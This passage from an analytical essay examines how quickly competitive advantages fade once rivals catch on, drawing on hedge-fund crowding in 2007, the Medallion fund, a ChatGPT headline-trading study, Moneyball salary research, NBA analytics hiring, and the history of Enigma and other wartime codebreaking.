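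Khandani and Lo call all this tentative because they could not see the funds' trades. They also ran their simulated strategy on August 1998, when Russia's default ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and found little or no effect, which suggests that far less money was in similar strategies then. In a second paper of the same name, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to date the forced selling of August 2007 more precisely. Their simulations suggest a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, after which market makers began to withdraw on 8 August.

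Secrecy may have made the crowding worse. The funds searched the same historical data with similar methods, and many used the same commercial risk-management software, so they could arrive at similar positions without copying anyone. Because nobody published their holdings, few managers knew how many others would be selling the same stocks. The half-life formula does not account for such an episode, in which a slowly fading advantage suddenly produced large losses and then recovered.

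### Medallion, a secret that lasted

The best-known secret strategy belongs to Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician and former Cold War codebreaker Jim Simons. Its Medallion fund earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years on that measure, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. The fund had one losing year after fees, and much of what its staff do is still unknown, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success*.

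Luck can't plausibly explain this. If a fund had an even chance of making money each year, the odds of 31 profitable years in a row would be about one in two billion. But the advantage on each trade may be very small. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, the firm's former co-chief executive, as saying that 50.75 per cent of its bets were correct. At that rate, the profit has to come from making a large number of bets.

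The fund has also stayed small on purpose, although the evidence is thin. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, a post on an investment blog, reports that Simons returned outsiders' money in 1993 or 2003, depending on the source, and that the fund appears to pay out large sums each year to keep its size constant. It may do this because a billion dollars growing at 66 per cent a year would pass $100 billion in a little over nine years, and trades on many tiny price errors probably could not absorb that much money.

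Renaissance's bigger funds, which accept outside investors, have generally earned lower returns than Medallion. In 2016 Medallion gained 25 per cent after fees, against 21.5 and 10.7 per cent for two of the others, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). That was a slow year for Medallion, so the usual difference is probably larger. Renaissance could not earn Medallion's returns on much larger sums, even with the same secrets, so part of the fund's durability comes from limiting how much it tries to earn. If Renaissance had left the profits in the fund, Medallion's percentage return would probably have fallen even with no imitators.

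Renaissance's Medallion fund shows that a secret advantage can last for decades, but a single survivor is little evidence of how often that happens, since funds whose secret methods fail within months get little coverage. Renaissance may have found one method that worked for 31 years, or it may have continually replaced its methods as each stopped working. The second seems more likely, because Khandani and Lo's strategy lost nine tenths of its return in twelve years, and a firm would hardly need dozens of PhDs to maintain a single discovery. Outsiders have no data that could settle the question.

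Secrecy did not keep Renaissance out of the crowded trades that lost money during one week of August 2007. In the middle of that week, the firm told investors that one of its key funds was down 8.7 per cent for the month, according to a newspaper report that Khandani and Lo quote.

### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

On 6 April 2023, two finance professors at the University of Florida posted the first version of a paper on whether ChatGPT could predict stock prices from headlines. Fortune published an interview with them fifteen days later (Brewster, *The researchers that discovered ChatGPT can predict stock price movements*, 2023). Recognition of this advantage therefore took about two weeks, and any investor with a subscription could try the method.

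Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, used ChatGPT to label headlines about 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. All the headlines dated from October 2021 or later, after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised what happened next. In the latest version (October 2025), buying on good overnight news and selling short on bad news, as labelled by GPT-4, earned 34 basis points a day before costs. That is more than half of what McLean and Pontiff's average predictor earned in a month. The gain fell to 19 basis points on the following day and was not statistically different from zero after that, so prices took about two days to absorb the news.

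The strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 from January to May 2024, a half-life of about a year. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of language models among investors is a likely cause, and call the evidence suggestive.

That half-life is uncertain because Sharpe ratios from short samples are noisy. Their standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is about 2 for the last quarter of 2021, 1 for each full year and 1.5 for early 2024. The ratio very probably fell, but the half-life could easily be several months longer or shorter than a year. The timing also fits poorly with traders' adoption of AI as the explanation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 came almost entirely before the public could use either.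 Some hedge funds were already using generative AI in 2022, but Lopez-Lira and Tang accept that changing market conditions may have contributed.

Trading costs limited the profits from the start, because the strategy replaces almost the whole portfolio every day. Over the full period it gained about 700 per cent with free trading, more than 300 per cent if each round trip cost 5 basis points, and more than 100 per cent at 10, but it lost money at 20. Only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have used it in its basic form. In an interview for i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic form had probably stopped working already, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

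Later papers have used the models in other ways. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) forecasts the whole stock market month by month from ChatGPT's reading of the news, and reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for simply holding the market. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned about the test period during training. The paper argues that the model was built to capture the general meaning of language, which changes little over time, but Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research showing that only tests on data from after the training period avoid the problem. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI agents can predict stock returns by nowcasting, or estimating present conditions before official figures appear.

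A better model might renew the advantage. Over the whole period, trading on GPT-4's labels gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5's, while trading on labels from small older models such as GPT-2 lost money. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was especially large on news that takes some interpretation, such as company insiders buying or selling shares. But when a developer releases a model to everyone at once, competing traders can upgrade on the same day, so only those who get a better model early or can trade on it more cheaply benefit.

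## Baseball and basketball after teams learned the method

Sports teams buy players much as funds buy shares. Results and salaries are public, so researchers can estimate what a skill was worth in a given year and what teams paid for it.

Larson's example of a fading edge came from baseball, and economists have argued over it for well over a decade. In 2002 the Oakland Athletics won 103 games with the third-lowest payroll in Major League Baseball (MLB). Rubin (2013) points out in *Market Efficiency of Statistics in Major League Baseball* that the New York Yankees won as many games on a payroll three times as large. Michael Lewis described Oakland's method in *Moneyball*, a bestseller published in June 2003, and after that every rival could read how it worked.

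### What Oakland bought cheaply

A baseball team gets 27 outs in a normal game. Each batter either makes an out or reaches base and may score. A batter can reach base by hitting the ball safely, or by letting four bad pitches go past, which earns a *walk*. *On-base percentage* is the share of a batter's turns that end on base, by a hit or a walk. *Slugging percentage* is the number of bases gained from hits (one for a single, four for a home run) divided by at-bats, which are turns not counting walks. A *point* is a thousandth of either measure.

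Here are two invented hitters, one who walks a lot and one who hits for power.

| | Walker | Slugger |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at bat | 600 | 600 |
| Walks | 100 | 40 |
| At-bats | 500 | 560 |
| Singles | 95 | 80 |
| Doubles | 20 | 30 |
| Home runs | 10 | 30 |
| Batting average (hits per at-bat) | .250 | .250 |
| On-base percentage | .375 | .300 |
| Slugging percentage | .350 | .464 |

The slugger gains 85 more bases from hits, but the walker makes 45 fewer outs, which gives teammates more turns at bat. According to Lewis, Oakland believed that other teams paid too much for the slugger. Paul DePodesta, who worked for Oakland's general manager Billy Beane, had calculated that a point of on-base percentage was worth three points of slugging. Players who got on base by walking were also cheap.

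### Prices before and after the book

Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested this with data from 1999 to 2004. They first estimated what each skill does for winning:

W = 0.500 + 2.03 × (OBP − OBP allowed) + 0.90 × (SLG − SLG allowed)

W is the share of games a team wins, OBP and SLG are its on-base and slugging percentages, and "allowed" marks its opponents' percentages against it. The equation accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in W across 150 team seasons. A point of on-base percentage is worth about 2.3 points of slugging in the equation, somewhat less than DePodesta thought.

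They then estimated what teams paid for each skill by regressing the log of a hitter's salary on both measures from the previous season, along with playing time, position and bargaining rights. From 2000 to 2003 the on-base coefficient was 0.84, with a standard error of 0.68, so teams paid little or nothing extra for getting on base. The slugging coefficient was 2.45. In 2004, the first season after the book, the on-base coefficient was 3.68 and the slugging coefficient was 2.18.

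A team of walkers would win about eight more games in a 162-game season than a team of sluggers with the same pitchers, according to the first equation. Yet the slugger would have earned about 24 per cent more than the walker between 2000 and 2003, according to the salary equation, while in 2004 the walker would have earned about 3 per cent more. Hakes and Sauer concluded that the market had corrected the mispricing as knowledge of it spread.

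### Could one winter be enough?

Teams had only one winter to sign players between the book's publication and the 2004 season. Stock predictors took two or three years after publication to lose half their return, so adapting by 2004 would be unusually quick.

The advantage may have faded quickly for several reasons. The statistics were public, so rivals did not have to collect their own. A player who is free to sign with any team goes to the highest bidder, so two or three teams that adopt the method can raise the price for everyone. Some teams had also started before *Moneyball* was published in 2003. Toronto hired J.P. Ricciardi from Oakland after the 2001 season, and Boston hired Bill James, the writer who had popularised this kind of analysis, at the end of 2002. The Los Angeles Dodgers then hired DePodesta before the 2004 season.

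James and Pete Palmer had documented the importance of getting on base by the mid-1980s, as a review in Baseball Prospectus notes, but most teams ignored them. Counting from then, recognition took about two decades. What changed in 2003 was that everyone could see a low-budget team winning with the idea.

The size of the 2004 jump is still hard to believe, because most salaries could not have moved that fast. A team sets a player's pay more or less alone for the first three seasons, and an arbitrator can settle it for the next three. A player can become a *free agent*, who may sign with any team, only after six years, and many free agents in 2004 were on contracts signed before the book came out. For the average across all hitters to rise more than fourfold, new contracts would have had to change far more than that.

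The 2004 estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1.60. The rise from 0.84 to 3.68 is therefore only about 1.6 times its own standard error, short of the usual threshold of 2, and could be partly luck.

More years of data support this. *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency* extends Hakes and Sauer's earlier work to 1986–2006. Rubin repeated the analysis for players eligible for free agency, whose pay should respond most. The table gives the yearly salary coefficients from both studies.

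| Season | On-base, all hitters | Slugging, all hitters | On-base ÷ slugging | On-base, free agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.53 | 2.49 | 1.0 | −1.04 |
| 2001 | 0.12 | 3.29 | 0.0 | −1.51 |
| 2002 | 0.81 | 2.31 | 0.4 | 2.19 |
| 2003 | 1.43 | 1.94 | 0.7 | 4.07 |
| 2004 | 4.11 | 2.32 | 1.8 | 6.01 |
| 2005 | 3.64 | 2.72 | 1.3 | −0.16 |
| 2006 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 1.0 | 2.06 |

Both on-base columns peak in 2004 and then fall. By 2006 the ratio for all hitters was back to its 2000 level. Hakes and Sauer wrote that the correction persisted "with some important caveats", and the 2006 figure must be one of them.

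### Later tests

Pooling several years reduces the noise. Rubin compared contracts beginning in 1996–2002 with those beginning in 2003–2011, about 1,150 observations in each group. A point of on-base percentage added 0.27 per cent to a free agent's pay in the earlier period and 0.63 per cent in the later one. The effect of slugging on pay barely changed. Brown, Link and Rubin (2017), in *Moneyball After 10 Years*, report the same result for free agents.

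However, on-base percentage made no difference to the pay of players who had not yet reached free agency, even years after the book. Baseball Prospectus calls this a puzzle, since arbitrators should eventually follow the market. Among free agents, the yearly coefficient was statistically significant in 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007, 2010 and 2011, but not in 2006, 2008 or 2009. Other things also changed in 2003. A new labour agreement shared more revenue with poorer teams and taxed the highest payrolls, and the steroid scandal may have made teams wary of sluggers.

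Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, argue that there was no lasting change. They used 793 new free-agent contracts from 1997 to 2012. On-base and slugging percentages are closely correlated (0.77 in their data) because a hit raises both, so an equation that lets the reward for only one of them change can attribute to it a change in the reward for the other. The rise in the on-base reward in 2004 was statistically significant only when they held the slugging reward fixed. When they split hitting into batting average, power and walks, only the reward for power rose after 2003. They conclude that the market was efficient both before and after *Moneyball* was published.

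Simmons and Berri's own figures fit poorly with that conclusion. In *Los mercados de trabajo en el deporte de equipo profesional* (2019), a survey of sports labour markets, they estimate that a 1 per cent improvement in power brought 0.34 per cent more runs and 0.93 per cent more pay, while the same improvement in walks brought 0.27 per cent more of each. They stress that the skills rank in the same order on both measures, but a team that bought walks got nearly three times as many runs for the same rise in pay as one that bought power, which is what Lewis said Oakland had noticed. Teams might reasonably pay extra for home runs because crowds like them, but that would not make power a better way to win.

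The main test in *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, by Farrar and Bruggink, is whether a dollar buys the same number of runs whichever skill a team spends it on, as it should in an efficient market. In team data for 2002–2006, ten points of on-base percentage added 28.5 runs a season and ten points of slugging added 17.4. In the 2006 salaries of 154 established hitters, ten points of either cost about $370,000 per player. Raising nine hitters by ten points would then cost about $117,000 per extra run through on-base percentage and $191,000 through slugging, so on-base percentage was still a bargain three years after *Moneyball* was published.

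Farrar and Bruggink agree with Hakes and Sauer about 2006, although they present this as a contradiction. Both find that teams paid about the same for a point of each skill that year, when a point of on-base percentage was worth considerably more. They disagree about 2004. Farrar and Bruggink also used the salaries players received in 2006, some of which must have been set by contracts signed before the book, and this would make the market look slower to adjust than it was.

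*A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer* (Audette, 2020) reproduces the original result, but the result does not hold up in later seasons. The on-base coefficient rises from 1.13 in 2000–2003 to 4.97 in 2004, as in the original. It then falls to 1.50 in 2005–2008 and 1.11 in 2009–2012, neither distinguishable from zero, before climbing to 3.57 in 2013–2017. Audette had no data on bargaining rights and used age instead, which probably adds error. The equation for wins holds up much better. From 1999 to 2019, a point of on-base percentage was worth nearly two points of slugging.

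Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, used better records of players' bargaining rights and a longer run of seasons, 1985 to 2012. They divided each skill's effect on salary by its effect on runs. A higher ratio means teams paid more for the same contribution to runs.

| Seasons | Walks | Power | Batting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
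| 1998–2002 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| 2003–2007 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 2008–2012 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Just before *Moneyball* was published, teams paid about three times as much for a run's worth of power as for a run's worth of walks. In the five seasons after it, they paid only about 1.2 times as much. But walks then cost nearly twice as much per run as batting average, which Baumer and Zimbalist see as an overcorrection. They suggest that for a while, a general manager who ignored analytics may have been better off than one who followed the book. However, the later fall from 1.04 to 0.83 is within the margin of error, and they treat the 2004 jump as a blip in a change that took decades.

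Congdon-Hohman and Lanning (2017), in *Beyond Moneyball*, compared free agents from 1988–90, 1998–2000 and 2008–10, and found a statistically significant reward for on-base percentage only in the last group. Between the second and third groups, the rise in that reward was not significant, but the fall in the reward for slugging was.

The evidence mostly supports the claims that getting on base was worth more than teams paid for it around 2000 and that teams paid more for it on average in the decade after *Moneyball* was published. It does not support the claim that the market corrected itself in one year. Baumer and Zimbalist date the correction to 2006 at the latest, which would put the half-life of Oakland's discount at no more than about three years from publication, close to the figure for stock predictors. It is unsettled whether any discount remained after that, because Farrar and Bruggink's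 test and Simmons and Berri's figures, both for veterans, suggest that some did.

### Wins after everyone hired analysts

Salaries show how rivals changed their bidding, but Oakland's goal was to win games. One team's record varies too much, and for too many reasons, to show when a method stopped giving it an advantage. Oakland won 91, 102 and 103 games in 2000, 2001 and 2002, and 96 in 2003, when *Moneyball* was published. It won 93 in 2006, then 76, 75 and 75 over the next three seasons, but recovered to 94 in 2012 and 96 in 2013.

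Baumer and Zimbalist used the league's official payroll figures and found that payroll had not steadily become a better guide to winning. It explained 17 per cent of the variation in teams' winning percentages in 1985–1997, 30 per cent in 1998–2002, 26 per cent in 2003–2007 and 17 per cent again in 2008–2012. Hakes and Sauer had thought payroll had become a better guide, as it should have if all teams had learned to value players correctly and bargains had disappeared. Perhaps teams had moved on to other undervalued skills, such as fielding. Baumer and Zimbalist say that teams now guard their analysis closely, and they expect the market to correct more slowly as a result.

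Later studies compare teams by how much analysis they do. Freeman (2016) used ratings that the sports network ESPN gave every team in the four big American leagues, and found no advantage for teams that had adopted analytics. The ratings covered only 2014, when the method was already well known in baseball. Chu and Wang (2019) studied baseball from 2014 to 2017. Teams that believed in analytics won somewhat more, but after adjusting for payroll, the size of the research staff mattered only in 2015. Both results are what one would expect if most of the advantage had already gone, but small samples and crude ratings could also explain them.

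Basketball teams adopted analytics later than baseball teams. In 2009 the 30 teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) employed 11 analysts in total, and in October 2022 they employed 132. According to an analysis by Vice, early adopters won seven more games a year than their opponents from 2013 to 2016, in an 82-game season. This comparison may overstate the analysts' effect, since a well-run team is likely to hire them early and to win for other reasons too.

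Wang, Sarker and Hosoi (2025), in *The Effect of Basketball Analytics Investment*, dealt with much of that problem by comparing each team with itself. They had 12 seasons for all 30 teams, 360 in all, between 2009–10 and 2023–24, and estimated

wins = 1.25 × analysts + controls + team effect + season effect

The team effect accounts for lasting differences between teams, such as a rich market, and the season effect accounts for leaguewide changes. The model also controls for player salaries, experience, injuries and how much of the roster had played together the year before. Each additional analyst was associated with 1.25 more wins, with a standard error of 0.55. A win cost about $9.3 million in player salaries, so one more analyst corresponded to as many wins as roughly $11.6 million in salaries.

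At that rate, Vice's seven wins would take five or six extra analysts, but the average team over the whole period had 2.2. So the early adopters were probably better in other ways too. The 1.25 estimate could also be too high, because a team whose owner has just become more ambitious may hire analysts and improve for other reasons in the same year. The headcounts are also rough, because a website pieced them together from staff directories, social media and insiders.

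The main text of the study does not test whether an analyst was worth less in 2022 than in 2009. But one team's win is another's loss, so the average stays at 41 wins however many analysts the league hires, and 1.25 wins is the gain from hiring one more analyst while other teams' numbers stay the same. A team with one analyst in 2009 had about 0.6 more than average, worth a little under one win. If it still had one in 2022, when the average was 4.4, it would have been about 3.4 behind and would have won around four fewer games than average, even with an analyst who was just as good at the job.

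A team can renew this lead, but it has to keep hiring analysts just to stay level, because headcount across the league grew by 29 per cent a year. Wang and colleagues think that extra analysts bring diminishing returns, but the evidence for that is weak, since the terms they added to test for it were not statistically significant. If each extra analyst is worth as much as the last, teams still have reason to keep hiring, much as trading firms have reason to keep buying faster connections.

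### When rivals copy a tactic or the league bans it

Baseball's *defensive shift* gave teams less of an advantage over each other as it spread. The fielding team would move three of its four infielders to the side of the field where a batter usually hit the ball. According to MLB's tracking data, teams used the shift in about 14 per cent of plate appearances in 2016 and about a third in 2022, when left-handed hitters faced it more than half the time. By then every team was using it, so although it still took hits away from batters, it gave a team little edge over its rivals.

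In 2023 the league banned the infield shift by requiring two infielders on each side of second base. Left-handers' batting average on balls in play rose from .283 to .295, a gain of roughly one hit for every 80 balls they put in play. Some of that gain could be due to chance or other rule changes, and it is small for a tactic that had changed how teams positioned their fielders.

Teams that copy a rival's method can also take it too far, as baseball teams may have done with walks. In the NBA draft, teams take turns each year to pick new players. Teams did well with the foreign players they drafted between 1999 and 2001. Other teams followed, and the foreign players they took in the first round after 2001 did poorly, according to work by Motomura that Simmons and Berri summarise.

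Teams do not always act on published data. The NBA has recorded rebounds and turnovers since the 1970s, and both matter a great deal for winning. Yet Simmons and Berri cite many studies in which points scored have the most influence on players' pay, draft position and playing time. Teams kept overpaying scorers for decades even though they had the data on rebounds and turnovers.

### Small leagues and levelling rules

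Baseball is especially useful as evidence because a skill's value to a team barely changes. Baumer and Zimbalist found no clear break over 28 seasons in how walks, power or batting average affected a team's results. So when the price of walks changed, teams must have been judging them differently. In finance, by contrast, a researcher who sees a return fall has to check whether the risk behind it fell too.

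The small number of teams limits this evidence. Chance alone moves an average baseball team's total by about six wins either way in a season, and an NBA team's by about four or five, so an advantage worth two or three wins can't be distinguished from chance in a single season. Wang and colleagues used 360 team seasons to measure an effect of 1.25 wins, and their margin of error was still wide.

Leagues also work to prevent long leads. All four big American leagues favor the worst teams in the draft. The National Football League and the National Hockey League cap payrolls strictly, the NBA caps them loosely, and MLB taxes the highest ones. A winning team therefore tends to slip back even if nobody copies its methods, so advantages look shorter-lived than they would be in an open contest.

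Some rules help an advantage last. A cap or a tax limits how much a rich team can spend to catch up with a clever poor one, and the rules on young players' pay stop rivals from bidding for them for six years. A team that spots talent before its rivals can therefore keep an underpaid player for much longer than a trader could keep a bargain, even after every other team has seen what the player is worth.

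## Codebreaking: what the archives show

Unlike a baseball team, a codebreaker can hide its results from its rivals, and it has good reason to, because the other side can end the advantage in a day by changing its cipher. How long a break lasts therefore depends largely on how long the other side goes without suspecting it and how often it changes ciphers anyway.

### How codebreakers attack a cipher machine

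Enigma, the German armed forces' main cipher machine, looked like a typewriter with lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors with scrambled wiring. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by another path, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. The rotors moved with every letter, so the substitution kept changing. The sender and receiver set up their machines identically, using a printed list that normally gave a new key for each day.

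From the end of 1938, army operators chose three rotors out of five, which gave 60 possible orders. Each order had 26³ = 17,576 positions, and ten plug cables could connect the letters in about 150 trillion ways. The total is

60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

Nobody could try them all, but codebreakers could use the fact that the reflector prevented Enigma from ever turning a letter into itself. Suppose they guessed that a message contained a particular 20-letter phrase, called a *crib*. Any position where a letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the enciphered text had to be wrong, which ruled out about 54 per cent of the possible positions, or 1 − (25/26)²⁰. Where the crib did fit, its letters and the enciphered letters formed closed loops. Whether those loops could all hold at once depended on the rotors and not on the plugs, so only about a million rotor settings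 were left to test. From 1940, British machines called *bombes* could test them.

Codebreakers using this method need to know the rotors' wiring and the operators' procedures, and to have a good idea of what the operators are likely to write. The key changes every midnight, and the codebreakers need some hours to find the new one, so they have to regain their lead each day. New wiring or a new procedure can make months of work useless.

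### Room 40 and the books that gave it away

In August 1914 the German cruiser *Magdeburg* ran aground off Estonia. The Russians recovered its code books and sent a copy of the main one to London, where it arrived in October. The Admiralty's new codebreaking section, known as Room 40 after its office, was soon reading much of the German fleet's radio traffic.

The German navy knew the ship had carried the books. It changed the keys used with them more and more often but kept the main book until May 1917, about two years and seven months after London received its copy. When the British fleet kept turning up in the right place, German officers tended to suspect spies and fishing boats.

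The British also learned to use decoded messages without revealing that they had broken the code. In January 1917 Room 40 decoded a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British government wanted the American government to see it, but not to learn that Britain was tapping the American cable that had carried it. A British agent therefore obtained the copy received by the telegraph office in Mexico City, and the German government searched for a traitor.

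British authors revealed the secret after the war. Winston Churchill, who had been the minister in charge of the navy in 1914, described the *Magdeburg* books in *The World Crisis*, whose first volume appeared in 1923. The old codes no longer had any value to Britain, so publishing seemed harmless. The German navy had taken about nine years to learn how badly it had been exposed, and it took three more to adopt Enigma, a machine it had turned down in 1918. The harm to Britain came in the next war, when it could read almost nothing of the German navy's Enigma traffic for the first 21 months.

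### Poland's six years

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, reconstructed the German army's Enigma in December 1932, helped by documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. For each message, an operator picked three letters as a starting position and enciphered them twice to guard against errors. Rejewski exploited this repetition, which meant that the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. With enough messages from one day, these pairs formed cycles whose lengths depended only on the rotors. The Poles compiled a card catalogue of the cycle lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings and could then look up the day's setting.

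The Germans kept improving Enigma. A new reflector in November 1937 forced the Poles to redo their catalogue. A new procedure on 15 September 1938 made the catalogue useless, and within weeks the Poles had designed two replacements, a set of perforated sheets and an electromechanical machine called the *bomba*. On 15 December 1938 the Germans added two rotors to the original three, raising the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles soon worked out the new wiring, because one German organisation was still using the old procedure. But they now needed ten times as many machines and sheets, which they could not afford. In July 1939 they gave their methods to Britain and France.

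The Germans made these changes without knowing about the Polish break. They found out late in 1939, after conquering Poland, according to Meyer's article *Der Fall WICHER*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2007. They captured deciphered German messages and noticed that the Poles had paid two mathematics students unusually well, but the prisoners they questioned did not explain the method. One German department kept the captured papers from another, whose head still doubted the story after the war.

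German experts re-examined the machine and saw that enciphering the starting position twice was a weakness. They didn't believe the Poles had exploited it, since that would have taken a special deciphering machine or a long run on punched-card equipment. The Poles had in fact built such a machine. As a precaution, the Germans dropped the double encipherment in 1940 and raised the number of plug connections from six pairs to ten. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, could not read the air force's main key for about three weeks that May. The Germans had fixed the right fault within months of the first evidence, even though they didn't believe anyone had exploited it.

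### The U-boat blackout of 1942

Captured documents let Bletchley read U-boat messages regularly from June 1941. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could no longer read their messages.

Bletchley had already worked out the new machine's wiring in December 1941, after a U-boat's operator used the fourth rotor by mistake. But there were now 26 times as many positions to test, and the bombes had only three rotors. In more than ten months the British recovered the keys for only three days, and each day's keys took six bombes about 17 days to find.

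Bletchley Park regained access to U-boat messages through a captured code book rather than a faster machine. On 30 October 1942, British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean and recovered the current book for short weather reports. U-boats sent these reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position so that weather stations with older machines could read them, which meant the British could break them with three-rotor bombes. Bletchley began reading the traffic again on 13 December, after 315 days without access. When the Germans replaced the weather book in March 1943, the British recovered in only nine days because they had found other short signals to use as cribs.

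Throughout the blackout, the British knew the method and the wiring but lacked the machine time. The Poles had faced the same shortage in December 1938. A defender who can't make a cipher unbreakable can still make breaking it require more resources than the other side has.

### How the Allies learned that their convoy cipher was broken

The German navy's radio intelligence service, the B-Dienst, had also been reading Allied messages. Since early 1942 it had been reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and Americans shared for convoy messages. Allied clerks used a code book to turn words into number groups, then added numbers from a table. The Germans had copies of the code book, according to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, part of a US Navy history. They could usually read part of a message once three messages, or sometimes two,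 had used the same stretch of the table. This happened often because convoys generated a steady flow of standard announcements, such as sailing telegrams and meeting points.

On the night of 18 February 1943, the U-boat command rearranged its patrol lines within 30 minutes and went on to attack convoy ON 166 with great success. The US Navy's Atlantic Section, which was reading the U-boats' own messages, now strongly suspected that the Germans had broken an Allied cipher. It still took three months to prove it:

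- German headquarters disguised its sources, as the Allies did. A message telling U-boats to expect a convoy could have come from an agent, a prisoner or an aircraft.
- The Americans who read the German messages did not have the Allied convoy orders to compare them with. Nobody seemed to know how often an order went out, or in which ciphers.
- Replacing a major cipher was complicated and expensive, so commanders wanted proof.

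In mid-May, three German officer-only messages repeated the contents of Allied dispatches closely enough to prove that the Germans were reading Naval Cipher No. 3. The Atlantic Section got access to the convoy files and matched the messages to them. Naval Cipher No. 5 replaced No. 3 on 10 June, about four weeks after the proof and almost four months after the first strong suspicion. The British had recorded earlier signs of a break and done nothing. The new cipher wasn't completely secure either, since the Atlantic Section proved one further compromise in October and another in November.

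| Break | How long it lasted | What ended it | When the users accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, main German naval code | October 1914 to May 1917 | New code book | From 1923 |
| Poland, German army Enigma | December 1932 to December 1938 | Routine improvements | In part, from 1939 |
| Britain, U-boat Enigma | June 1941 to February 1942 | Fourth rotor | 1974 |
| Germany, Naval Cipher No. 3 | Early 1942 to June 1943 | New cipher after proof | May 1943 |

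Only one of the four breaks ended because the cipher's users had proved that their cipher was broken, and they had very strong evidence because they were reading the other side's messages. The times in the second column therefore measure how often navies and armies changed their ciphers more than how fast they detected a break.

### Using a source without losing it

Using a decrypted message risks revealing that somebody decrypted it. In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read out Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government moved its diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, which use each random key only once and are unbreakable if clerks use them properly, and Britain lost access to messages it had been reading for years.

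A simple model shows when holding back pays. Let u be the share of the intelligence that commanders act on and g the value per month of acting on all of it. Let r be the monthly chance that the enemy changes its cipher for its own reasons, and k × u² the added chance that comes from use. The square means that suspicion grows faster than use, since each new coincidence makes the earlier ones look stranger. The expected total value is

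g × u / (r + k × u²)

and it is highest when u = √(r/k). With illustrative values of 4 per cent for r and 36 per cent for k, the best policy is to act on a third of the intelligence. The source then yields about 4.2 months' worth of full value, against 2.5 if commanders act on everything. If the enemy is likely to change its cipher soon anyway, r is high and there is less reason to be careful. And if suspicion merely grows in proportion to use, the total keeps rising with u and restraint gains nothing. The model also treats a month of intelligence now and a month next year as equal, which commanders in a losing battle would not.

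Meyer reports that the Allies usually sent an aircraft to sight a supply convoy or U-boat before attacking it, so that the crew would blame the aircraft rather than a broken code. They were less careful about U-boat rendezvous. German staff noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every one between 3 and 11 August 1943. The sinking of a tanker at another rendezvous in March 1944 led the German navy to give each U-boat its own cipher settings.

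### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

German experts repeatedly investigated Enigma's security, and every inquiry certified the ciphers as secure. In *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff asks why, despite these inquiries, the Germans never realised how thoroughly the Allies were reading their messages.

German experts kept trusting Enigma partly because they started from the wrong calculation. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames statistics that neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines. The huge number of settings protects a cipher only against someone who has to try them all. *Search for Security*, a study of the German navy's surviving investigations, finds that the investigators used flawed methods and would not take fairly obvious warning signs seriously. They preferred to blame agents and, above all, Allied radar, which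 was a plausible explanation because the Allies did have better radar.

Direct warnings did not change this. In August 1943 the U-boat command recorded a report from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma, but did little about it, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of Ratcliff's book. An Allied prisoner in North Africa had also described a large British and American "park" of punched-card machines, presumably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Meyer writes that nobody followed it up.

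Meyer judges the Germans less harshly than Ratcliff does. In Meyer's view, by 1944 they were behaving as if they knew that the Allies were reading Enigma, and had forbidden users to send secret information over it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Germans suspected that traitors or captured documents had given away the keys, and the navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943. But the Germans refused to believe that anyone could solve the machine itself. To protect against stolen keys, they issued more keys and spread messages among them, which also made the codebreakers' work much harder. They never doubted the teleprinter cipher that the British called Tunny, which Bletchley was also reading.

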